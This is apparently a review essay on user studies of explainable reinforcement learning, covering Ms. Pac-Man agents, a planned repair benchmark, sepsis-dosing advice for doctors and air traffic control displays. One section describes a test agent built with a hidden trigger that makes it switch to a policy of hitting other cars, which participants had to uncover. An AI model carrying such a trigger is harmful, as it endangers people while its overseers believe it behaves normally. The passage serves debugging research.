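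Satisfaction and accuracy sometimes rise together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) found that their summaries and answers to users' queries improved both. But in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) found that people considered several kinds of explanation more or less useful depending on whether the goal was to predict an agent's behaviour or to understand it.

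### Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that then become edible, and one for surviving. The fourth received a penalty for every step it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

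The researchers recruited 100 people online. For each question, participants saw one moment of a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and picked one of the four goals. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected in each of the next 40 steps
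- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table, "confident" covers the top two of five confidence levels.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Average self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
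| Action description | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With the videos, 44 people got at least three of the four questions right, compared with 5 to 9 for each of the other explanations. About 5 in 100 people would get at least three right by guessing.

Accuracy also depended on the agent's goal. With videos, people did best at identifying the agent that hunted pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst at identifying the one that ate dots (40.5%), which they mistook for the pill hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly. With expected rewards, people did better than guessing mainly because they identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, the average was about 30%. With action descriptions, people identified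 the agent that tried to survive 46.5% of the time, but part of that score reflects a preference for answering "survival", which they chose in 144 of 400 answers although it was correct in only about 100.

SARFA's overall score is within the range of chance, but people weren't choosing at random. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to die, people most often thought it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a goal may differ from those the network uses. SARFA is meant to explain a single action, so a map could be faithful and still mislead people about the agent's goal.

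People were often confident when they were wrong. Those who were "very confident" about an action description were right in only 20.8% of cases. For the videos, accuracy did rise with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. (Four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also right, but five are too few to matter.)

Self-rated understanding was also a poor guide to accuracy. People rated action descriptions almost as highly as videos, but answered correctly about half as often with the descriptions. They rated expected rewards lowest, although accuracy with them was second-highest. Across individuals, ratings of understanding and ease of use did not correlate with accuracy. An auditor's report that an explanation made the agent's goal clear is therefore weak evidence that the auditor has identified the right goal.

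The study used only one game, with a single observation per question, whereas a real audit could draw on hundreds. Some participants said that the instructions or explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. The comparison also favoured the videos, because they showed a stretch of behaviour while the saliency maps and action descriptions covered one decision. No control group watched an ordinary clip of the agent, so it is unclear how much the search for similar training situations added.

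### Saliency maps and reward bars

An earlier study shows that people can get better at describing an agent without getting better at predicting it. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people with no AI training to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw bars with a separate Q-value for each type of reward, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts.

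People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Taken separately, the reward bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012) and the saliency maps a weaker one (p = 0.086).

Predictions didn't improve in the same way. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group got better over the session. At three decision points, the group given both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Some people given both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, while people in the control group could use a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. The group given both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

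The reward bars did reveal a fault. The agent's Q-values predicted penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it attacked enemies, because they still reflected random attacks on friends during training. Eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw the bars noticed this, and none of the other participants did.

Saliency maps also take practice to read. Iyer and colleagues showed people a video of Ms. Pac-Man, then asked whether a set of object saliency maps matched it. Participants were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. Guessing would give about 50%.

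### Adding explanations to policy summaries

Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps make policy summaries more useful (*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*). They divided 133 people into four groups, who all watched clips of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The clips were chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and shown with or without saliency maps drawn over the video. Participants described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose the better agent from each pair.

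| Clips | Better agent chosen, no maps | Better agent chosen, with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

Choosing better clips made a significant difference when there were no maps. Adding maps didn't make a significant difference with either kind of clip, although the rise from 54% to 65% was close to significant (p = 0.06). The maps also didn't help people pick the important objects. Written descriptions improved slightly when people had both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and maps, mainly because more people realised that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man.

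Most participants never mentioned the maps when they explained their answers. Maps that change from frame to frame are hard to follow, and people didn't know how to interpret them. One participant wasn't sure whether an agent that "looked" around the board was better than one that focused on a small area. Participants with AI training did better with maps than without them when choosing between agents, but each group had only four or five of them. Researchers would have to test developers and auditors separately to find out whether the maps help them.

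In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They ran one study with simulated driving (127 people after screening) and one with Ms. Pac-Man (159 people). Participants compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping right, and said which the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

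Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS summaries without bars beat random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man. Adding bars to HIGHLIGHTS summaries worked no better overall than adding them to randomly chosen states, though it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with bars and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with random clips alone. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap considerably.

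Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the reward bars unusually well, because it asked about the preferences that the bars display. People with bars also saw still images, while the others watched videos, so the format may account for some of the difference. People with bars answered better but were no more confident or satisfied than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos.

### Letting people search for clips

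In all of these studies, the researchers or their program decided what participants saw. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let people search recordings of an agent instead. Users choose from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The program turns these choices into a logical formula. For example, a user who wants to see the agent start in lane 1 behind a car, get clear of the car and finish in lane 4 gets

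lane1 ∧ behind ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ F G(lane4)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point", and G means "from then until the end of the clip". The program reads the recording forwards until it finds where a matching clip could end, then backwards to find where that clip starts. It needs only recordings and a way to recognise features such as lanes, so an auditor could use it without the agent's weights.

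Most people learned the menus quickly. After about ten minutes of training, 38 people without a background in logic answered six multiple-choice questions about searches and clips. On four of the questions, around 90% of them answered correctly. Nearly all the mistakes came from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip or from confusing "behind" with "in front of".

To test debugging, the researchers built a driving agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen. It then switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger, eight with ASQ-IT and five with a set of 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. They watched two videos of the fault, suggested possible triggers, and then used their tool to check them.

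Amitai and colleagues report better performance with ASQ-IT. But Rachum and colleagues point out that the HIGHLIGHTS group made more correct guesses at first, and that ASQ-IT's advantage appeared only when people checked their ideas. Searching may help more with testing a suspicion than with forming one. Thirteen participants are too few to establish this, and the first author sat with each of them and sometimes corrected misunderstandings.

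The sessions also show how a search tool can encourage people to stop too soon. In an earlier task with four possible triggers, one participant saw the same odd behaviour in 12 videos for the third option and never tested the fourth. Participants in the first study wanted to see emergency vehicles and obstacles on the road, which the menus didn't offer. Like a HIGHLIGHTS summary, the program can show only what someone has recorded, so an empty result isn't a sign that the agent is safe.

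### Working alongside an agent

Team tasks test whether people can use an explanation while they are busy with something else. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had people cook with an agent in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative kitchen game. One part of the agent picks a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out, so the researchers could turn the agent's actual choice into a short message. Constant messages overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so the researchers limited messages to important moments, at least six seconds apart.

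The 38 participants each played four 80-second games with text messages, spoken messages or none. Those without messages averaged 125 points and those with them averaged 114, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Given the spread of scores, the true effect of the messages could plausibly range from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. The study is too small to show that messages lower scores, but it makes a large benefit unlikely for players like these, almost all of whom had plenty of gaming experience.

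Scores rose fastest with spoken messages, by 11.2 points per game compared with 5.4 without messages, but this difference could also be due to chance. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later games. The agent also sometimes changed subtask halfway through, so a message that was accurate when it appeared could soon be wrong.

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, a 2025 study, found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well the team performed.

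### Scoring explanations by repair

No study has yet compared many explanation methods on the task that matters most to a developer, fixing a broken agent. Rachum and colleagues designed their planned benchmark, EvalXRL (August 2026), to make this comparison, but they have not yet published results.

The plan is to give a language-model coding agent a faulty reinforcement learning agent, its source code and one explanation method. The coding agent can use the method as often as it likes within a budget, run experiments, retrain the faulty agent and submit a fix. A separate program that it can't alter then scores the repair:

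score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P is the agent's performance on the task, and P_clean is the performance of a version that never had the fault. The benchmark limits the score to between 0 and 1. Suppose the faulty agent earns 8 points and the clean one 20. A repair that brings it to 17 scores 9/12 = 0.75. If the coding agent reaches 14 without any explanation method, it scores 0.5, so the method gets credit only for the difference of 0.25. A repair that lowers performance to 5 would score −0.25 before the limit, and the researchers plan to report these negative values too, so that harm doesn't look like a lack of effect.

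In another control, the coding agent receives a plain description of the fault. If it still can't fix the agent, the difficulty is in the repair, not the diagnosis. The researchers plan to test faults including a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a traffic-light agent trained on quiet roads but used at rush hour. They plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method. They expect different methods to help with different faults, and at least one method to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

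Scoring by performance avoids having to judge whether someone understood the fault, but it only works on a test where the fault affects performance. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the faulty agent could do as well as a clean one, which would make the formula's denominator zero and leave the score undefined. The benchmark's designers planted the fault, so they can choose a test that reveals it, but an auditor often doesn't know what to test for.

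### A model in place of a person

The main argument for using a language model instead of human engineers is that running every method on every fault several times with people would take far more time and money. Coding agents also do a growing share of engineering work, so Rachum and colleagues argue that it is worth knowing which explanations help these agents, even if the results don't carry over to people.

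Whether they carry over is uncertain. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared models with people in a study of how accurate news headlines seemed. The models could reproduce the presence and direction of an effect, but not necessarily its size. That might be enough to discard a useless explanation method, but not to choose between two good ones. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested fourteen text-and-image models as stand-ins for people in evaluating explanations. They expect such tests to complement user studies, not replace them.

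Rachum and colleagues believe that a method that fails to help a model is unlikely to help a person. The Ms. Pac-Man results give some reason to doubt this. Videos helped people most there, but a coding agent that works mainly through text commands may get little from them. A method can also help a model but not a person, since a model can read a table of 10,000 Q-values that no person would get through.

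A strong coding agent may also not need the explanation. It could find a discount factor of 0.3 by reading the source code, or recognise a common bug from its training data. Every method would then score about the same as no method, even if some would help an auditor without access to the code. Comparing each method with the control reveals this problem but doesn't solve it. The result also depends on the quality of each method's instructions, so a low score could reflect poor documentation.

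To check how far the results apply to people, Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 people with software engineering experience and comparing their verdicts with the model's. They would ask the participants to predict and diagnose the agent's behaviour, but not to repair it, because repair also tests programming skill. Until then, they regard EvalXRL as a way to filter methods before testing them on people.

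## Do these tools help professional operators?

Most participants in user studies so far had no professional experience of the task. Professionals such as doctors and air traffic controllers might get more from an explanation, because they can recognise a bad reason, or less, because they already know what they want to do. Much of the evidence about professionals concerns a single decision in intensive care.

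### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill the patient. The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, is a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of both.

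*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that sorts patients' measurements into 750 states and chooses between 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The training program uses hospital records divided into four-hour periods. It calculates the value of a policy in every state, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The result is a table of up to 18,750 Q-values, not a deep network. An auditor can look up any of them, but a doctor who sees 71 for vasopressors and 64 for fluids still doesn't know why the first number is higher.

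Nobody can check these recommendations against a correct answer. Each patient receives one course of treatment, and the outcome of the alternatives remains unknown. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, note that experts don't agree on the best treatment and that no good simulator exists in which to try the alternatives. Researchers therefore estimate a policy's value from past patients, often with weighted importance sampling:

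V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Gᵢ is patient i's return, and the weight wᵢ is larger the more closely the patient's treatment matched what the policy would have done. Suppose survival gives a return of 100 and death gives −100, and three patients have weights of 8, 1 and 1. If the first survived and the other two died, the estimate is (800 − 100 − 100)/10 = 60, with 80% of the weight on the first patient.

Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 99.5 for the AI Clinician and 0 for human clinicians. If their scale also ended at 100, the first figure would mean that almost every patient survived, and it is much more likely that the method overestimates.

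They also tried a check that doesn't require knowing the correct treatment, by defining four decisions that they considered obviously dangerous. One was to give a patient with very low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid. Human clinicians made one of the four decisions in 2.2% of the recorded periods, and the AI Clinician would have done so in 2.0%. Retraining it with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision lowered its rate to 1.9%. But when blood pressure was very low, clinicians had withheld treatment in this way 54% of the time. Either they made a serious mistake in more than half of these cases, or they sometimes had a good reason that the records don't contain, so it is uncertain whether the decisions on the list are always errors.

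### Advice with and without reasons

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the AI Clinician's advice changes what doctors prescribe. Each of 86 intensive care doctors worked through 16 cases on a computer and chose a dose of each drug. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In the rest they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of the measurements that contributed most to them.

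| Extra information | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to what doctors prescribed for the same patients without extra information, and they count both increases and decreases. Showing doctors the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, had a statistically significant effect on their doses of both drugs, while showing them other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation did not measurably increase the effect.

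The explanation could still have been useful. A good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and these two effects could cancel out in an average. The researchers couldn't separate them because they had no correct dose for each patient. But doctors spent about 80 seconds on a case whether or not they had an explanation, so they probably didn't study it closely. Some commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. An implausible reason is a valuable clue for an auditor that the policy has learned something odd, provided the explanation is faithful, but a doctor with a patient waiting may just ignore it.

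Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness on average. Their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't find out by asking its staff how much explanations influence them.

The advice also made doses vary less between doctors when the suggested dose was lower than what they would otherwise have prescribed, but more when it was higher. A hospital that introduced such a system to make treatment more consistent could therefore make it less consistent for some patients.

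### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors catch dangerous AI advice. The study used a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each of 38 physicians examined six patients. They chose doses, saw an AI recommendation with explanations, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

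The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each physician, rather than taking them from the AI Clinician or any other AI system. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably also have prevented the dose. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the share who "rejected" unsafe advice, without mentioning these requests. After physicians decided, the nurse sometimes argued against their decision from a script, but persuaded them to change the dose only 5% of the time.

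These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well doctors would do in practice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe may have made the errors easier to catch. In addition, a third of the advice was unsafe, far more than a hospital would accept. Suppose only 1 in 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped the same proportions of safe and unsafe ones as in the study. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose does no harm if the doctor's own choice is as good, but a system that doctors overrule this often can't improve care much. Doctors might also become less careful if they rarely saw a dangerous dose.

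Doctors can reject a recommendation and still move towards it. The researchers measured this as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor first chose 100 ml of fluid per hour. If the AI advises 200 and the doctor settles on 120, the influence is 0.2. With the same influence, advice of 600 would raise the dose to 200. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice. The study may have been too small to detect one, but the percentage of doses that doctors would stop clearly doesn't measure all of the advice's effects on their decisions.

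### Where the doctors looked

The explanations on the ward included four kinds of information: how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than the alternatives', the predicted effect on the patient's short-term risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training examples. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the physicians looked.

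The physicians looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but this difference was not significant. With so few physicians, the study could have missed a real increase. The physicians also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

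This makes sense if the doctors recognised the bad doses at once. Someone who has just chosen a moderate dose doesn't need a list of important measurements to see that an extreme one is wrong. Explanations might matter more when the advice is only slightly wrong, but the study didn't include such cases. The study also couldn't show whether a faithful explanation helps, because the explanations described an AI system that didn't exist.

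What doctors looked at didn't match what they said was useful. They rated the training examples least useful, at 1.4 out of 4, but looked at them more than at the other three explanations, relative to the space each took up. Perhaps the doctors found the examples hard to understand.

The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices fall under the later date, according to the National Law Review. The doctors on the simulated ward showed that they could override an extreme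 dose, but they could have done so without understanding the system's limits.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues used advice from a real learned policy. They retrained the AI Clinician on the records of 18,143 patients and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from the same database. They chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done in similar cases.

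Every clinician treated the first patient without the AI. For the second they saw its recommendation as text, for the third they also saw a chart of important measurements, and for the fourth they saw a chart that compared five possible treatments. They chose the same treatment as the AI 33% of the time without seeing its recommendation and about 42% of the time when they saw it, whichever version they had. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with text alone. Because the order was always the same, growing familiarity could explain part of that difference.

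The recordings show why agreement is a crude measure. Half of the clinicians "negotiated" with the AI, such as by accepting its advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or by agreeing with a treatment but delaying it. Seven ignored the AI completely. Three either accepted each recommendation in full or rejected it, and two followed at least part of every recommendation.

The AI may also have moved clinicians away from the usual treatment without getting them to adopt the one it recommended. Clinicians matched the choice made by a majority of senior doctors 63% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time with it, but only 6 of the 36 decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice fully matched the AI's. These differences weren't statistically significant. A policy's estimated value assumes that doctors follow it exactly, and nobody has estimated the value of the resulting mix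 of clinicians' and AI choices.

The chart of measurements had a more basic problem because it explained a different step from the one clinicians wanted to understand. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of the 750 states a patient belonged to, then showed the measurements that contributed most to that prediction. This helps explain why the AI grouped a patient with certain others, but not why it recommended one treatment over another for that group. One clinician asked why a low level of urea in the blood would lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the AI when the chart didn't explain this. The study therefore provides little evidence about explanations that compare two actions directly.

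Some objections were to the AI itself rather than to its explanations. It recommended a dose for the next four hours from a fixed set that included 75 ml of fluid, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient further, for example with an ultrasound scan or by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded. The AI had no such information, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of its recommendation could not have supplied it.

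### When doctors beat their advice

The largest of these experiments, run in late 2025, did have a standard for judging decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case, without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating.

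The AI in this experiment was not trained by reinforcement learning. It came from an earlier study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026). Its network was trained to reconstruct patient records from corrupted copies. For a new patient, the system uses this network to find the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The experiment therefore shows how doctors use imperfect advice, but it doesn't test how good a learned policy is.

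On the records of 6,928 other patients, the system's estimated value was significantly higher than that of the doctors' decisions. For patients whose plausible treatments differed greatly, the system's estimate was slightly lower than the doctors', but the uncertainty was large. The researchers chose their six cases for this kind of complexity.

Physicians saw one of three kinds of advice, and each also decided one case without advice. The last column of the table is an estimate of how often they would have chosen an optimal treatment if they had always followed the advice.

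| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation alone, as did doctors who saw no advice. The relevant baseline is therefore the 47.1% that doctors achieved without advice. None of the three kinds of advice made a significant difference from that baseline, but the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). The clearest result is that doctors did better with one recommendation than with a list of options to avoid (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to encourage independent thinking.

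Doctors may have adapted poor recommendations instead of accepting or rejecting them. The possible treatments formed a grid of fluid and vasopressor options, so a doctor could choose one next to the recommended treatment. Doctors did this in 38.8% of decisions when the single recommendation was poor, compared with 25.5% without advice (p = 0.09). When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than ones further away.

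With only six cases, this could partly be luck. If the best treatment happened to be one step from the poor recommendations, any small adjustment would look like good judgement. Doctors' rate of accepting the exact recommendation also rose from 8.0% to 26.8%. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so doctors were not just filtering out the bad recommendations.

Warnings could do harm too. When the system wrongly listed good treatments as ones to avoid, doctors chose them 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. An uncertainty alarm that goes off when the agent is right could similarly lead operators to reject good actions.

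A further study, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, plans to ask 350 clinicians whether they can tell an AI system's treatment recommendations from those of real clinicians. If they can't, its designers would take that as a strong early sign of safety. However, the 228 physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time without help, so in complex cases a system could resemble a doctor and still often recommend a suboptimal treatment.

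### Telling doctors how uncertain the advice is

None of these experiments compared doctors who saw an estimate of the AI's epistemic uncertainty with doctors who didn't. In the 2023 experiment, the AI suggested a single dose with no range around it. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors might follow the AI's advice more if it came with an estimate of its certainty. For safety, doctors should also follow the advice less when the uncertainty is high, so an experiment would have to measure both effects.

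The comparison chart in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* ranked five treatments by their Q-values and used colour to show how often doctors had given each one to similar patients, which gave a rough idea of how much data each estimate was based on. One clinician wanted to restart vasopressors but chose fluids after seeing how few doctors had restarted them. Another objected: "I'm highly suspect of what other people do." If a treatment was rarely given, the colour could mean either that the AI had little evidence about it or that doctors disapproved of it, and these are different reasons for caution. Agreement with the AI was no higher with this chart than with text alone.

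The system in the 2026 experiment shows what such a display could add. Suppose 60 of the 100 similar patients received one treatment and 12 of them died, while 5 received another and none died. The death rates are 20% and 0%, so the system would recommend the second treatment unless its designers had excluded rare ones. But even if the second treatment's true death rate were also 20%, all five patients would survive about a third of the time. A doctor would know to be careful only if the display showed "0 deaths among 5 patients" along with the recommendation. Each group is smaller when similar patients received many different treatments, which may be one reason the advice was worse in complex cases.

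More information can be unwelcome, though. Doctors who saw several options sometimes got conflicting ones, and one wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The conflicts may have accurately reflected the evidence, but these doctors did no better than those without advice.

Outside medicine, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* tested people who diagnosed spacecraft faults with the help of an AI agent. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the most advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. The experiment varied the uncertainty of the situation and the detail of the explanation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an uncertainty display. The participants were also diagnosing faults, not supervising a learned policy.

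### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have even less time than doctors to read an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested a display with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. A program suggested route changes for aircraft that were about to come too close together.

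The program was a genetic algorithm, which solves each conflict by searching and has no learned policy. One display showed only the recommended routes and instructions. The other added a heat map of the alternatives, with green areas where an aircraft could fly safely and red areas where it would come within 7 nautical miles of another. A controller could check, for example, whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right. The heat map showed the consequences of different actions, whereas a saliency map shows the importance of different inputs.

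Brain activity measurements indicated a lower mental workload with the heat map. Participants were also slightly more willing to use the system (p = 0.048), but didn't expect the heat map to improve their work more than the plain display would. In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought the heat map would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

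The researchers didn't report whether the heat map helped controllers reject a bad route, and they collected data from only one scenario per display. A lower workload could mean that the controllers understood the suggestion more easily or that they checked it less.

*Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) presents three methods for explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning. One marks which aircraft most affect the agent's decision, another maps which action the agent would take in different situations, and a third uses readable rules to show whether the agent is following its route or avoiding a collision. In a test with 26 people from industry and science, understanding improved by 19–61% depending on the task, and trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale. These agents are closer to the kind in question, but better understanding in a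 study doesn't show that controllers could supervise such an agent while directing traffic.

Some tools proposed for air traffic controllers have not been tested with users. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a DQN to steer a single simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. They used gradients to score each input. The coordinates of the zone's centre had high scores when the aircraft was close to the zone, which the researchers interpret as the agent concentrating on safety.

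But the zone was always at the centre of the grid. The agent could have learned to avoid that area from the aircraft's position alone, and training gave it no chance to learn what a change in the zone's coordinates would mean. A high score therefore doesn't show that the agent would avoid a zone somewhere else. Before showing the map to a controller, a developer could move the zone, as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and see where the aircraft goes.
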